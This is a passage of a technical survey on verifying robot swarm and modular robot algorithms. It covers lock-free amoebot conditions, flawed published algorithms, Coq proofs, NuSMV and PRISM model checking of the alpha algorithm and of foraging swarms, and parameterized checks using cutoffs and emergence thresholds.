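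The canonical model includes these events by treating all communication as messages that take time to arrive. Each rule has a *guard*, which is a condition on the module and its neighbors, and a list of operations the module performs if the guard is true. If several modules try to expand into the same position, exactly one succeeds.

### When an algorithm needs no locks

Daymude and colleagues give three conditions under which an algorithm that works one module at a time also works when any number of modules act at once:

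1. The algorithm is correct if modules act one at a time in any order, even if the scheduler neglects some modules for as long as others have something to do.
2. Once a module's guard is true, it stays true until that module acts, whatever the other modules do.
3. An action with a true guard always succeeds, and it has the same effect as it would if no other module were active.

These conditions are enough because any run with overlapping actions can be reordered into a run with one action at a time and the same final configuration. No other action depends on the one that started last, so the rest of the run would still be valid without it. That action would also have the same effect if it ran alone after everything else had finished, so it can be moved to the end. Repeating this with the remaining actions removes every overlap. The first condition then guarantees that the final configuration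 is correct. It also rules out an infinite number of successful actions, which a run would need to go on forever.

The robots on the track violate the third condition. If A moved after B had finished, A would travel 40% of 3.6 meters instead of 40% of 4 meters.

Daymude and colleagues present an algorithm that meets all three conditions. It arranges any connected group of modules into a hexagon, or as close to one as their number permits. The hexagon grows in a counterclockwise spiral from a single seed module. Modules on its surface travel clockwise until they reach the next free place in the spiral, and the others trail behind them. A contracted surface module may expand into the position ahead if that position is empty. No other module can take the position first, because all the surface modules travel in the same direction and the others only follow. The guard therefore stays true until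 the module acts.

The argument that the modules don't deadlock resembles the one for TERMES. An expanded module is stuck only if it is waiting for an expanded module behind it. The group is finite, so the last module in the chain can contract.

### What the lock method requires

Daymude and colleagues warn that the third condition may be hard to meet in general, so they offer a second method. It takes an algorithm designed for modules that act one at a time and puts a lock around each action.

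A module first tries to lock itself and all its neighbors. If it fails, it tries again later. If it succeeds, no other module can move the locked modules or change their memories, so the module can check its guards reliably. It then carries out an action whose guard is true and releases the locks. Before contracting, it releases any neighbors it is about to lose contact with.

Locks apply to modules but not to empty positions, so two modules on opposite sides of a gap may still try to expand into it at the same time. A module therefore expands before it writes anything to memory. If the expansion fails, the module has nothing to undo and releases its locks.

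The original algorithm has to meet four requirements:

- **Termination:** every run with one active module at a time comes to an end.
- **Validity:** any action with a true guard succeeds if all other modules are inactive.
- **Phase structure:** each action does its reading, writing and calculating first and then makes at most one movement. It uses no locks of its own.
- **Expansion-robustness:** suppose each module temporarily ignores neighbors that have only just expanded next to it. The algorithm must still terminate, and only in configurations it could have reached anyway.

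The last requirement is there because a module may expand into the area after its neighbors have been locked, and the locks don't cover it.

If an algorithm meets these requirements, Daymude and colleagues prove that the locked version always terminates, and that it ends in a configuration the original could have reached with one module acting at a time. This guarantee covers only the end of the run, so a designer who needs the structure to stay connected at every moment has to prove that separately. The model also assumes that modules never crash, and a module that failed while holding locks could block its neighbors permanently.

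It isn't clear how many algorithms are expansion-robust. An earlier version of the method had a stricter requirement instead, and nobody knew whether any algorithm with moving modules could meet it. The revised paper shows that the hexagon algorithm meets the new requirement, but that algorithm works without locks, so it is weak evidence that locks are useful. Algorithms in which nothing moves, such as those that elect a leader, are automatically expansion-robust.

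### Published algorithms that turned out to be wrong

In the *pattern formation* problem, robots start at different points in the plane and must form a given pattern, at any scale and in any orientation. Fujinaga and colleagues published an algorithm for asynchronous robots in the *SIAM Journal on Computing* in 2015. Cicerone and colleagues report that the algorithm is flawed. They say Fujinaga and colleagues published an attempted patch, but later confirmed privately that the algorithm could not easily be fixed and that they had given up trying.

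That last claim is secondhand and comes from researchers who propose a replacement. Still, the patch is good evidence that Fujinaga and colleagues accepted that the original needed repair.

The 2020 replacement divides pattern formation into smaller problems, solves each one and proves that the solutions work together. Cicerone and colleagues say that it fully characterizes the problem. They also recommend the approach to other designers as a checklist for writing and reviewing proofs. This should make it harder to overlook a case, but the new proof is also long and written by hand, so similar mistakes are still possible.

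Cicerone and colleagues list several other results with errors. Two 2016 papers by Bramas and a coauthor needed major revisions, as did a manuscript by Dieudonné and colleagues. A 2019 paper by Pattanayak and colleagues left out starting configurations with more than one axis of symmetry. Doan, Bonnet and Ogata used model checking, the automatic exploration of every reachable state, to find mistakes and missing cases in a 2014 algorithm for robots on a ring. Peer review has repeatedly missed such errors, but a list of known cases can't show how common they are.

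### A collision on a ring of ten places

Bérard, Lafourcade and colleagues found a collision in another ring algorithm and published every step that leads to it in *Formal verification of mobile robot protocols* (2016). In the algorithm, three robots patrol a ring whose number of places is at least ten and not a multiple of three. Each robot must visit every place again and again. No two robots may ever occupy the same place or swap places along an edge.

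On a ring of ten, the collision involves five rules:

- If all three robots are side by side, the two at the ends step outward.
- If two are side by side and the third is one empty place away, the third steps away from them.
- If one robot is equally far from the other two, it steps in either direction.
- If two are side by side and the third is two empty places away, the member of the pair farther from the third steps away from its partner.
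- If the gaps between the robots are one, two and four empty places, the robot between the two smaller gaps steps into the gap of one.

The model checker found no error under the fully synchronous scheduler (256,315 states explored) or the semi-synchronous one (407,175 states). Under the asynchronous scheduler, it found the following run. The places are numbered 0 to 9, and place 9 is next to place 0.

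| Step | Event | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | All look. A computes a move to 9 and C a move to 3. | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | C moves, but A is delayed. | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | C looks again and computes a move to 4, but is delayed. | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | A makes its delayed move. | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | B is equally far from both others and steps to 0. | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | A looks and steps away from B. | 8 | 0 | 3 |
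| 6 | B looks and computes a move to 9, but is delayed. | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| 7 | C makes its delayed move. | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| 8 | C is equally far from both others and steps to 5. | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| 9 | A looks and computes a move to 9. | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| 10 | A and B both move to 9 and collide. | 9 | 9 | 5 |

At step 6, B is between the two smaller gaps, so the last rule sends it to place 9. C's delayed move then changes the gaps. By step 9, A is between the two smaller gaps, and the same rule sends it to place 9 as well. The collision depends on three delayed moves, one by each robot. Someone checking the proof by hand would have to think of all three to notice the collision.

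Bérard and colleagues fixed the algorithm by changing the second rule. When two robots are side by side and the third is one empty place away, the robot in the pair that is farther from the third now moves. After step 1, that robot is A, and under the new rule it moves to 9, which is the move it already has pending. A therefore makes the same move whether it acts on an old snapshot or a new one, and C stays where it is.

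They checked the corrected algorithm by computer on rings of 10, 11, 13, 14 and 16 places. The largest check took about 36 minutes and involved more than four million states. For all larger rings they wrote a proof by induction, which sorts the possible arrangements into types and shows that each type leads to the regular patrol after finitely many steps. The result for a ring of a thousand places therefore still depends on a proof done by hand.

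### Proofs that a computer checks

A *proof assistant* is a program that checks proofs. A person writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and a relatively small part of the program, the *kernel*, accepts the proof only if every step follows. Mathematicians have used the proof assistant Coq (now also called Rocq) to check a proof of the four-color theorem.

Pactole is a Coq library for proofs about mobile robots. *Swarms of Mobile Robots*, by Courtieu, Rieg and colleagues, explains that Pactole expresses the execution model, the problem, the robots' algorithm and the proof in a single formal language. Its theorems can cover any number of robots moving in continuous space, which ordinary model checking can't do. Pactole's scheduler, called a *demon*, chooses which robots act in each round and gives each of them a new coordinate system.

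In *gathering*, all robots must meet at one point that nobody has chosen in advance. *Impossibility of Gathering, a Certification* (2014) presents a Coq proof that this is impossible in general if half of the robots start at one point and half at another. Each robot sees its own group and an equally large group somewhere else. The demon can choose the coordinates so that the other group always appears in the same direction and at the same distance. The robots have no memory, so they compute the same relative destination every time.

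If that destination is the other group's location, the demon activates everyone, and the two groups swap places. Otherwise, the demon activates one group at a time, and the moving group never lands on the other. Either way, two equal groups remain after every round.

This argument depends on the demon being able to leave robots out of a round. If all robots acted together and always completed their moves, they could meet by moving to the midpoint.

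*Certified Universal Gathering in R^2 for Oblivious Mobile Robots* (2016) gives an algorithm, with a Coq proof, that gathers any number of robots in the plane unless they start in two equal groups. The robots must be able to count how many others share a point, and the scheduler is semi-synchronous. Together with the earlier impossibility theorem, this result settles which starting configurations permit gathering in that model.

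The Pactole library also includes a proof that robots can't explore a ring and then stop if the number of robots divides the number of places on the ring. Bérard and colleagues note that the same reasoning applies to endless patrols, which is why their three robots need a ring whose size isn't a multiple of three.

Work on the library continues. The Pactole project lists a 2025 paper by Bonnet, Bramas and colleagues with a certified gathering algorithm for the semi-synchronous model. The algorithm is *self-stabilizing*, meaning it recovers from any starting state, and the paper's title describes it as "color-optimal".

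The main drawback of this approach is the labor it requires. Altisen, Durand and colleagues note in *Eviter un obstacle avec des robots lumineux* that the user has to supply the complete proof, while the software helps list the cases and catch mistakes. They also write that, as far as they know, the library doesn't support robots that signal with colored lights, though the title of the 2025 paper suggests that this may have changed.

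In their own 2026 method, a program generates candidate sets of rules for two robots with lights that must explore a grid and get around an obstacle. The program then simulates each set on small grids. In one case study, each of the five candidates passed 324 simulations. A person then proves by hand that the result also holds for other starting positions and larger grids.

*Autonomous Mobile Robots on a Computing Field* (2026) also combines a computer search with a written argument. It presents an algorithm for gathering robots on a grid whose cells have their own states. The robots meet at the cell of the lowest robot in the easternmost occupied column. In the computer search, the algorithm succeeded from all 2,625 placements of up to three robots in a five-by-five box and all 1,820 placements of four robots in a four-by-four box. It also succeeded in random trials with up to 100 robots.

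The paper calls this machine verification, but no proof assistant checked the general theorem, which has only a proof sketch. The search is strong evidence for small groups, but it can't rule out a problem that first appears with five robots in an unusual arrangement, which the random trials could easily miss.

### What a checked proof leaves unchecked

A proof assistant confirms that a proof establishes the theorem as written. People still have to decide whether the theorem says what they meant.

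The two robots on the track show how a model's definition of collision can miss a real one. Suppose the model treats each move as an instant jump and defines a collision as two robots at exactly the same point. At the end of the asynchronous run, A is at 4 meters and B is at 3.6, so the model records no collision, but on a real track A would have hit B on the way. A proof assistant would still accept the definition.

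Bérard and colleagues avoid a similar problem by requiring that two robots never occupy the same place and that they never swap places. In their asynchronous model, the first requirement implies the second, because if two neighbors can swap, one can also move first and land on the other. But in a synchronous model, the robots can swap in a single step and be in separate places both before and after. Without the second requirement, the specification would permit robots to drive through each other.

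They also say that turning the original algorithm's informal description into a formal model was arduous. They proved that their model behaves identically when translated into the model checker's input language. But no such proof can link the model to a description in ordinary prose, so an error made in writing the model could pass all the later checks.

The certified gathering theorem treats robots as points and lets any number of them occupy the same location. Amoebots and physical robots can't share a location, so an engineer would have to replace "at the same point" with something like "close together" and prove a different theorem. The theorem also assumes a semi-synchronous scheduler, which excludes the outdated snapshots that caused the collision on the ring.

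*Safety and Versatility* (2023), a set of lecture slides on certified robot algorithms, separates writing a specification from writing its proof and emphasizes that specifications should be easy to write. This is sensible, because a reviewer who trusts the proof assistant's kernel can concentrate on the definitions and the theorem. If those are hard to read, the reviewer may approve a correct proof of the wrong statement.

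Sometimes the proof assistant checks only part of the argument. In *Bidirectionality is Necessary in Cellular Machines for Exact-Arrival Multi-Agent Path Finding*, Aono (2026) studies a network of simple computing cells that plans routes for several agents. Each agent must start and finish at fixed places and times. Each cell represents one agent at one place and time, and must output whether that agent's route passes through that place at that time.

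Aono proves that information sometimes has to flow from later moments to earlier ones, using an example with only twelve cells and two agents. One agent has a choice of branches early on, and one branch leads to a later conflict with the other agent. The correct choice depends on that conflict, but if messages travel only forward in time, information about it can't reach the early cells. Aono compares two routing requests and shows that no forward-only machine of the specified kind can handle both correctly, however many rounds it runs.

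The proof assistant Lean 4 checked the finite facts about the twelve-cell network and the contradictions that come from comparing the two requests. Aono states that the "semantic bridge", the cone lemma and a counting argument are ordinary written proofs instead. The bridge, as its name suggests, has to connect the checked facts, which concern one small network, to the large class of forward-only machines that the theorem covers. If the bridge contains a mistake, the theorem could be unproved even though every Lean-checked lemma is true.

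The paper lists "machine-checked proof" among its keywords, so a reader who saw only the keywords could easily overestimate what Lean had checked. Aono reduces this risk by separating what is proved from what is mechanized, both in the abstract and in a ledger.

Aono is similarly careful about the word "necessary" in the title. The result applies to a particular routing task, a particular class of machines and a specially constructed network. The definition of the machine class has nine clauses, and Aono explains that each closes a loophole. For example, all cells must stop at a time that doesn't depend on the request. Otherwise, a machine could use its stopping time to convey information that its messages weren't allowed to carry. If Aono had forgotten that clause, Lean could still have accepted every lemma about the twelve cells.

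## Exhaustive checking of a collective of fixed size

A model checker, like the one that found the collision on the ring of ten places, needs only a model and a property, not a written proof. But the model has to be finite, which for robots usually means a fixed number of them in a small, simplified space. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) calls model checking the most widely used approach to verifying robotic systems.

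### Turning robots into a finite model

The *alpha algorithm*, which Nembrini described in a 2005 doctoral thesis, keeps a swarm together using only short-range radio. Each robot drives forward and regularly broadcasts a message, which any robots in range answer. If the number of answers falls below a threshold, α, the robot turns around because it may be leaving the swarm. Once it has enough neighbors again, it turns in a random direction, which keeps the swarm from collapsing.

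Dixon, Winfield and colleagues (2012), in *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, checked this algorithm with NuSMV, an open-source model checker. A real robot can be anywhere and face any direction, so they put their robots on a square grid with four headings and steps of one square. A robot has two modes, "forward" for normal driving and "coherence" for trying to get back to the swarm. It counts as connected if at least α other robots are in the eight squares around it, and α is 1 at first. In each step it moves one square, following one of four rules:

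- In forward mode and connected, it keeps its heading.
- In forward mode and disconnected, it turns around and switches to coherence mode.
- In coherence mode and disconnected, it keeps its heading.
- In coherence mode and connected, it turns left or right and switches to forward mode.

If another robot is in the way, it sidesteps, backs up or, failing that, stays put.

A robot on a 5×5 grid has 25 possible positions, four headings and two modes, which gives 200 states. NuSMV combines one copy of this state machine per robot into a joint model, which has 200 × 200 = 40,000 states for two robots and 8 million for three.

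The joint model also needs an environment and a scheduler. The environment is an empty grid where a robot that drives off one edge reappears at the opposite one. Dixon and colleagues tried four schedulers. In the first, all the robots move together. In the second, they take turns in a fixed order, and in the third, the order can change from round to round. The fourth is fair asynchrony, in which one robot may take any finite number of steps before the others move.

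### Writing the property and reading the counterexample

*Temporal logic* adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every moment from now on", and F means "now or at some later moment". If con₁ stands for "robot 1 is connected", the property for two robots is

G F con₁ ∧ G F con₂

In words, at every moment each robot is either connected or will be later, so a robot may lose contact with the swarm but always regains it. F con₁ alone would be useless, because the robots start out connected and the formula would already be true. Reversing the operators to F G con₁ would require robot 1 to stay connected permanently from some point on, which is more than the designer wanted.

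This is a liveness property, so NuSMV searches for a loop of states in which some robot stays disconnected. It found the following run for three robots that move together on a 5×5 grid. Each pair gives the column, then the row. North is up, and row 4 is next to row 0.

| Moment | A (heading north) | B (heading north) | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0,0) | (0,1) | (1,0), heading south, connected |
| 1 | (0,1) | (0,2) | (1,4), heading south, disconnected |
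| 2 | (0,2) | (0,3) | (1,0), heading north, disconnected |
| 3 | (0,3) | (0,4) | (1,1), heading north, disconnected |
| 4 | (0,4) | (0,0) | (1,2), heading north, disconnected |
| 5 | (0,0) | (0,1) | (1,3), heading north, disconnected |
| 6 | (0,1) | (0,2) | (1,4), heading north, disconnected |
| 7 | (0,2) | (0,3) | (1,0), heading north, disconnected |

The state at moment 7 is the same as at moment 2, so the run can repeat forever. C detects that it has no neighbors and turns around, but by then it is two rows behind A, and all three robots move at the same speed, so it does not catch up. A and B are still neighbors, which meets the threshold of one, so neither turns back.

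### Faults in the algorithm and faults in the model

A counterexample shows that the model violates the property, but someone still has to work out whether the real robots would do the same. The algorithm needs repair if they would; otherwise the model needs to be corrected.

Dixon and colleagues checked two robots on grids from 5×5 to 8×8 and three robots on 5×5 and 6×6 grids. The property failed in every case under fair asynchrony and both kinds of turn-taking. When all the robots moved together, it held for two robots and failed for three.

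Dixon and colleagues attribute the two-robot failures to the model. In one failure, two robots drive north, one a row ahead of the other. The leader takes its turn first and is immediately out of range, because a step is as long as the radio range. Both robots then turn around, one after the other, and drive south forever, still two rows apart. Real robots move at almost the same speed and check their connections several times per step, so both would react at nearly the same moment. Fair asynchrony is even less realistic, since one robot may take hundreds of steps while another stands still. Dixon and colleagues had expected it to be the best model of independent robots, but concluded that moving all the robots together was more realistic.

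Strong evidence indicates that the three-robot failures come from a flaw in the algorithm. Nembrini had already described the problem, which arises when a single link connects a robot or group to the rest of the swarm. He had designed a successor, the beta algorithm, to overcome it. Neither doubling the radio range nor raising α to 2 removed the failures. Dixon and colleagues reproduced the same kinds of run in a separate simulation and proved that, when the robots move together, a failure that doesn't depend on the grid wrapping around also exists on every larger grid.

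The two-robot success is less convincing because it depends on a scheduler chosen after the others had failed. In *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours*, Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2015) rejected that scheduler because it lets two robots swap squares, which real robots can't do. They wrote their own model of the algorithm, with explicit collision avoidance. In their model, the property held for two robots taking strict turns on a 5×5 grid, although it had failed for Dixon and colleagues. Antuña and colleagues say someone needs to investigate whether either model is wrong.

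A model can also make a property true by assumption. The sample input that Dixon and colleagues published includes a constraint that the two robots are never in the same square. NuSMV discards any state that violates this constraint, so a check that the robots never share a square would pass whatever rules they followed.

The formula can also hold when the swarm has split into several groups, as Dixon points out in *Verifying Properties of Robot Swarms*, a set of slides from 2015. With α set to 1, four robots could separate into two pairs, and every robot would still count as connected. This can't happen with two or three robots, but the formula would be too weak for a larger swarm.

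Simulations of Nembrini's robots typically used 40 of them, with values of α from 5 to 15. Dixon and colleagues argue that two or three robots are a harder test, because a small swarm has few spare links. This makes tiny models good for finding faults, but proving a property for two robots is very weak evidence that it holds for 40.

### State explosion

Each additional robot multiplies the number of joint states by the number of states one robot can have, a growth called *state explosion*. On an 8×8 grid, three robots have about 134 million joint states, and tracking variable turn-taking raises this to about 2.8 billion. Most two-robot checks took less than two minutes, while some three-robot checks took several hours. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) describes probabilistic checks in which each robot's model stayed very close to its real controller. These checks were feasible only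 for fewer than four robots.

One remedy is to merge states that differ in ways that don't matter, such as when the whole swarm is shifted two squares east. Antuña and colleagues do this by recording where the robots are relative to one fixed reference robot. In principle, this divides the number of states by the number of squares times the number of headings, or 256 on an 8×8 grid. For three robots, it raised the largest grid they could check from 8×8 to 16×16. On a 6×6 grid, it cut one check from almost 10 hours to 7 minutes.

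It helped much less with the number of robots. Antuña and colleagues could not finish checking four robots within their five-day limit, but they found a counterexample after restricting the starting positions. A restricted search can disprove a property by finding one run that violates it, but proving the property requires checking every run.

A more drastic remedy is *counter abstraction*, which records how many robots are in each state and ignores which ones. Say each robot can be in one of six states. Five robots then have 6⁵ = 7,776 joint states. A list of six counts that add up to five can take only 252 values. For n robots with k states each, the two numbers are

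kⁿ and (n + k − 1)! / (n! (k − 1)!)

If each of fifty robots can be in any of six states, a checker that tracks every robot individually faces 6⁵⁰, or about 8 × 10³⁸, global states, far more than any computer's memory can hold. If it records only how many robots are in each state, the number falls to 3,478,761, which an ordinary computer can handle.

Some lists of counts are more likely than others. There is only one way for all five robots to be in the first state, but there are 120 ways to put one robot in each of the first five states. *The Power of Synchronisation* (2017), which applies counting to networks of oscillators, uses this number of arrangements to calculate the probability of each starting state. *Multi-Scale Verification of Distributed Synchronisation* (2018) relates such a model to one that represents each oscillator separately. The detailed model can match each step of the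 counting model with a series of smaller steps.

### Foraging robots

In *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours*, Konur, Dixon and Fisher used counting to study swarms of 100 to 500 robots that look for food. At any time, each robot is searching, grabbing an item, depositing it at the nest, going home without food, or resting. It moves between these states according to fixed probabilities and time limits. Food adds to the swarm's shared energy, and searching uses that energy.

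Konur and colleagues used PRISM, a model checker that can calculate how likely a property is to hold. They write that PRISM can handle models with as many as 10¹⁰ states. Fifteen separate copies of a five-state robot would together have more states than that, even without the time limits. They therefore used a single copy of the state machine with a counter on each state, and wrote equations for how the counters change at each step.

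One of their questions was how likely the swarm is to keep at least the energy it started with, once it has had 2,000 seconds to settle down:

P=? [ (t < 2,000 ∨ energy ≥ starting energy) U t = 10,000 ]

P=? means "what is the probability that", ∨ means "or", and U means "until". For this formula, PRISM computed a probability of 0.59 that, until the clock reaches 10,000 seconds, either fewer than 2,000 seconds have passed or the energy is no lower than at the start.

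The check covered swarms of 100 to 500 robots and chances of finding food from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.01. The equations give the expected number of robots moving from state to state, rounded to a whole number, so little or nothing seems to be random once the swarm size and the chance of finding food are fixed. The 0.59 therefore looks more like the share of settings in which the swarm keeps its energy than the chance that any particular swarm will do so. Someone deploying 200 robots in a place with little food would need a separate result for that case.

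Other results describe a swarm whose food becomes scarcer over time. The swarm started with 2 million units of energy and never fell below 1.9 million. The probability that it would end above 3 million was 0.31.

"All possible runs" here means all runs of the averaged model. In a real swarm, far fewer robots than expected can find food in a given hour by chance, and the averaged model leaves this out. Rounding causes little trouble with hundreds of robots, but it could be badly misleading with a few. If three robots are searching and each has a 10% chance of finding food, the expected number of finds is 0.3, which rounds to zero, so in the model none of them ever finds food.

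### Why counting loses the shape

The foraging model has no positions, and Konur and colleagues also left out the maneuvers robots make to avoid one another. These omissions are acceptable for a question about energy if the probabilities already reflect distances and crowding, but not for a question about shape.

The three squares from earlier show why. Suppose a model counts how many modules have one neighbor and how many have two. The L and the straight line each have two modules with one neighbor and one module with two, so the model represents the starting and finished configurations identically. Counting can even hide a broken structure. Eight ring-building robots that all have the label c may form one ring of eight or two separate rings of four, and the count is eight in both cases.

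Adding each robot's position to its state lets the model represent the collective's shape again, but brings back much of the state explosion. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Ant-Based Positionless Swarming*, Gainer, Dixon and Hustadt tried a compromise for small aircraft searching for a person on the ground. They counted the aircraft at each point of a coarse grid without tracking which was which. Even so, on a computer with 196 GB of memory, they could exhaustively check only swarms of five, six and seven. For swarms of up to 20, they used PRISM to sample a few hundred or a few thousand random runs, which gives an estimate but can miss rare events.

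### Checking modular robots

Checks of modular robots differ mainly in how much of the robot's geometry they represent. Hillah, Kordon and Petrucci (2008) represented almost none of it in *Application des méthodes formelles à la robotique modulaire*. They modeled a robot that meets an obstacle, stops, chooses a suitable configuration, forms it and moves on. Their model is a *Petri net*, a diagram in which tokens move between places. Each token carries a module's number, and the place it occupies shows what that module is doing.

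Their first model had six modules, 26 places and 18 transitions. When the obstacle was one the robot knew how to cross, the model had only 536 reachable states. It satisfied a formula requiring that, if the obstacle was a piece of wood, every run would eventually lead to the "spider" configuration and to all six modules moving normally again. But the model treats forming the spider as a single event, so the result shows only that the modules agree on a configuration, not that they can physically build it.

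Hillah and colleagues then added the six ways of moving described by the designers of SuperBot, a real modular robot. This model grew from 324 states with two modules to 4,398,438 with seven, increasing almost sevenfold with each of the last few modules. The check exposed a gap in the design. When several ways of moving suit the same terrain, different modules may choose different ones, and the robot then deadlocks when it tries to change shape. Hillah and colleagues suggest a majority vote, with one designated module deciding if the others can't agree.

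CKBot is a modular robot from the University of Pennsylvania whose modules can form both chains and lattices. In *Self-Reconfigurable Modular Robots and their Symbolic Configuration Space*, Baarir, Hillah and colleagues described the robot by its connections and joint angles, ignoring which module was where. Swapping two identical modules leaves the robot the same for practical purposes, so one *symbolic configuration* can represent all the arrangements that differ only by such swaps. Unlike a plain count of modules, it still records how they fit together.

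For ten modules that start in a line, this reduced the number of configurations from about 4.285 × 10¹¹ to 59,049. For an eight-module crawler, it reduced the number from about 10 billion to 124,652. Most of the searches stopped at eight modules because the prototype used too much memory.

The ten-module result is less impressive than it looks. Baarir and colleagues allowed each joint three angles, which gives exactly 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. This suggests that the search from a straight line found different ways to bend it but no new ways to connect the modules. Their model also stores connections instead of coordinates, so the program had to detect and discard configurations in which two modules occupied the same place. A planning program can use the resulting map to look up a route from one configuration to another, usually within a few milliseconds, but the study did not test whether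 modules that follow local rules would take that route.

Knospler, Pagliocca and colleagues (2025) used a similar approach on hardware in *Realizing Modular Self-reconfiguring Soft Robots through Inter-module Communication and Model Checking*. Electrical signals from the connectors show which of the air-powered modules are attached, and a program computes the configurations the robot can reach from its current one. In experiments, they reconfigured a small physical system.

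Mrázek, Jonáš and Barnat, in *Reconfiguring Metamorphic Robots via SMT*, kept the full geometry, including the position and orientation of every module. They wrote a logical formula that has a solution exactly when the robot can get from one configuration to another in a given number of steps without breaking apart or colliding with itself. A general-purpose solver then looks for a solution, which gives the plan. If the solver proves that there is none, the robot can't reach the target configuration in that number of steps, but a longer plan may still exist.

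Mrázek and colleagues tested tasks with up to ten modules and gave each solver about 40 minutes per formula. When a plan existed, the solvers found it in just over a third of cases. They could prove that no plan existed only when there were few modules and few steps. The researchers also had to check joint movements at intervals, for example every 90 degrees, to make the problem manageable for most solvers, so the check could miss a collision partway through a turn. They judged the method too slow to use on real robots.

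## Checking a collective of any size

Suppose the modules in a chain number themselves, much as the Kilobots do with their gradient numbers. The seed at one end is number 0, and each module after it adds one to the number of the module before it. Any module numbered 0 acts as a seed and starts a new shape. Each module stores its number in three bits, so the number after 7 is 0.

Every chain of up to eight modules works correctly. In a chain of nine, the last module gets the number 0 and acts as a second seed, so the collective starts building in two places. A model checker would pass the first eight sizes, and those results would not reveal the failure at nine.

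A programmer who knew about the three bits would expect this problem, but other effects of size are harder to predict. In one model, the alpha algorithm kept two robots together but failed with three.

*Parameterized verification* means proving a property for every size of a system at once, where the parameter is the number of participants. *Safety Analysis of Parameterized Networks with Shared Counters* (2026) credits the setup to German and Sistla, who studied networks of any size in which every participant runs the same finite program. *Parameterized Reachability for Register Machines with Data* (2026) notes that the problem is hard even with finite programs, because an unlimited number of participants produces infinitely many global states. No procedure can solve it for all systems, so each method works only for some systems or some properties.

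Two common methods reduce infinitely many checks to a few. One is to find a *cutoff*, a size beyond which the answer can't change, and check the sizes up to it. The other is to build a finite *abstract model* that can simulate every run of a swarm of any size. If no run of the abstract model violates the property, no run of a real swarm does either, to the extent that the robot model is accurate.

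A procedure is *sound* if every answer it gives is correct, and *complete* if it always gives an answer. A *partial* procedure sometimes gives none.

### Emergence as a threshold

In *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015) model a swarm of n robots as n copies of one template robot. Each of the template's states combines a square on a finite grid with some private memory. The grid wraps around at the edges, and all the robots act in step. A robot's next state depends on its current state, its own action, the environment, and the set of actions that robots within range have just taken. The set shows which actions occurred but not how many robots took each.

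An added robot can start in the same state as an existing robot and always take the same action as that robot. The set of actions within range of each robot then stays the same, so the others can behave as before. A larger swarm can therefore do everything a smaller one can, and possibly more.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio call a property *emergent* if it holds in every swarm of at least t robots, for some number t called the emergence threshold. It may or may not hold in smaller swarms. This definition avoids the disputes about surprise and the observer's role, but it also admits trivial properties such as "every robot is on the grid", which holds in swarms of any size.

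Their procedure finds a threshold in three steps:

1. **Build the abstract model.** The property refers to some small number of robots, m. The model tracks m robots exactly, and for all the others it records only which states contain at least one robot.
2. **Cut off repetition.** The procedure unrolls the model's runs into a tree and stops following a branch once it has repeated a cycle too many times for the formula to tell the difference. The limit depends on how deeply the formula nests its temporal operators.
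3. **Count the robots.** For each branch, the procedure calculates how many robots are enough to carry out all the moves. The largest of these numbers, plus m, is t.

Adding robots beyond t introduces no behavior that affects whether the property holds, so one ordinary check with t robots gives the result for every larger swarm. If the property holds in that check, it is emergent. The procedure is sound and complete for this class of models, though t may be higher than necessary.

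Kouvaros and Lomuscio applied it to the beta algorithm, Nembrini's successor to alpha. When a robot loses contact with another, it counts how many of its remaining neighbors can still detect the lost one. If the count is below a threshold β, the robot turns around. If it gains neighbors, it turns left or right at random, and otherwise it drives forward.

The property was that every robot *knows* it will eventually become permanently connected to all the others. In this logic, a robot knows a statement if it is true in every reachable configuration in which that robot's own state is the same. On a 5×5 grid with a range of one square and β set to 0, the emergence threshold was 16. The property fails for 16 robots, so it fails for every larger swarm.

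This is weak evidence against the beta algorithm itself. Taken literally, the rule never makes a robot turn around when β is 0, because no count is below zero. The check is also a weaker test of the method than it appears, because Kouvaros and Lomuscio had not yet implemented the procedure. They write only that a model checker "would return false" for 16 robots, and they give no running time. The answer is still easy to believe. If two groups can start two columns apart with every robot facing north, no robot gains or loses a neighbor, and the groups drive north forever without meeting.

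### When three robots are enough

Kouvaros and Lomuscio also studied the stricter question of whether a property holds at every size, including small ones. Their method, in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (2015), starts with a similar abstract model, a drastic form of counter abstraction in which the count for each state is either "none" or "at least one".

When a robot leaves a state, this model has no record of whether others remain there, so it allows the state either to become empty or to stay occupied. Some of the resulting runs are impossible for any real swarm, so a violation found in the abstract model may be a false alarm. However, any property that holds in the model holds for swarms of every size.

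If the abstract check fails, the procedure looks for a cutoff. It compares a swarm of two robots with the abstract model, then a swarm of three, and so on. It stops at a size where the swarm can reproduce all the relevant behavior of the abstract model and extra robots can't block actions that all robots must take together. Ordinary checks up to that size are then enough to decide the question for swarms of any size. The procedure is sound, but it may never finish because some swarms have no cutoff.

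For the alpha algorithm on a 5×5 grid, it found a cutoff of three in about nine minutes. The property that each robot knows it will keep regaining contact with the swarm held for two robots but failed for one and three. Because three is the cutoff, the property also fails for every larger swarm. The three-robot failure is the kind Dixon and colleagues found, in which a lone robot trails a pair forever.

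Checking the three-robot swarm took 15 seconds and involved 177,243 states. Five robots took 197 seconds, and seven ran out of time, so nobody could have reached this conclusion by checking one size after another. (The published table lists 2.76 × 10³⁴ states for five robots. Going from one robot to three multiplied the states by only about 420, so this figure may be a mistake or a different kind of count.)

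Dixon and colleagues had already shown that the three-robot failure persists on larger grids, and the cutoff shows that it persists in larger swarms. But both results apply to a fixed value of α, the number of neighbors a robot needs. Kouvaros and Lomuscio give α as 2, although their results fit a value of 1, since each robot in a pair can have at most one neighbor. The cutoff does not cover the higher values used in Nembrini's simulated swarms.

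### Properties with a time limit

These two methods show whether a failure is possible but not how likely it is. *Verifying Emergence of Bounded Time Properties in Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (Lomuscio and Pirovano, 2018) models robots that choose their actions at random, with fixed probabilities for each state. A typical property to check is "with probability at least 0.9, robot 1 is connected within ten steps".

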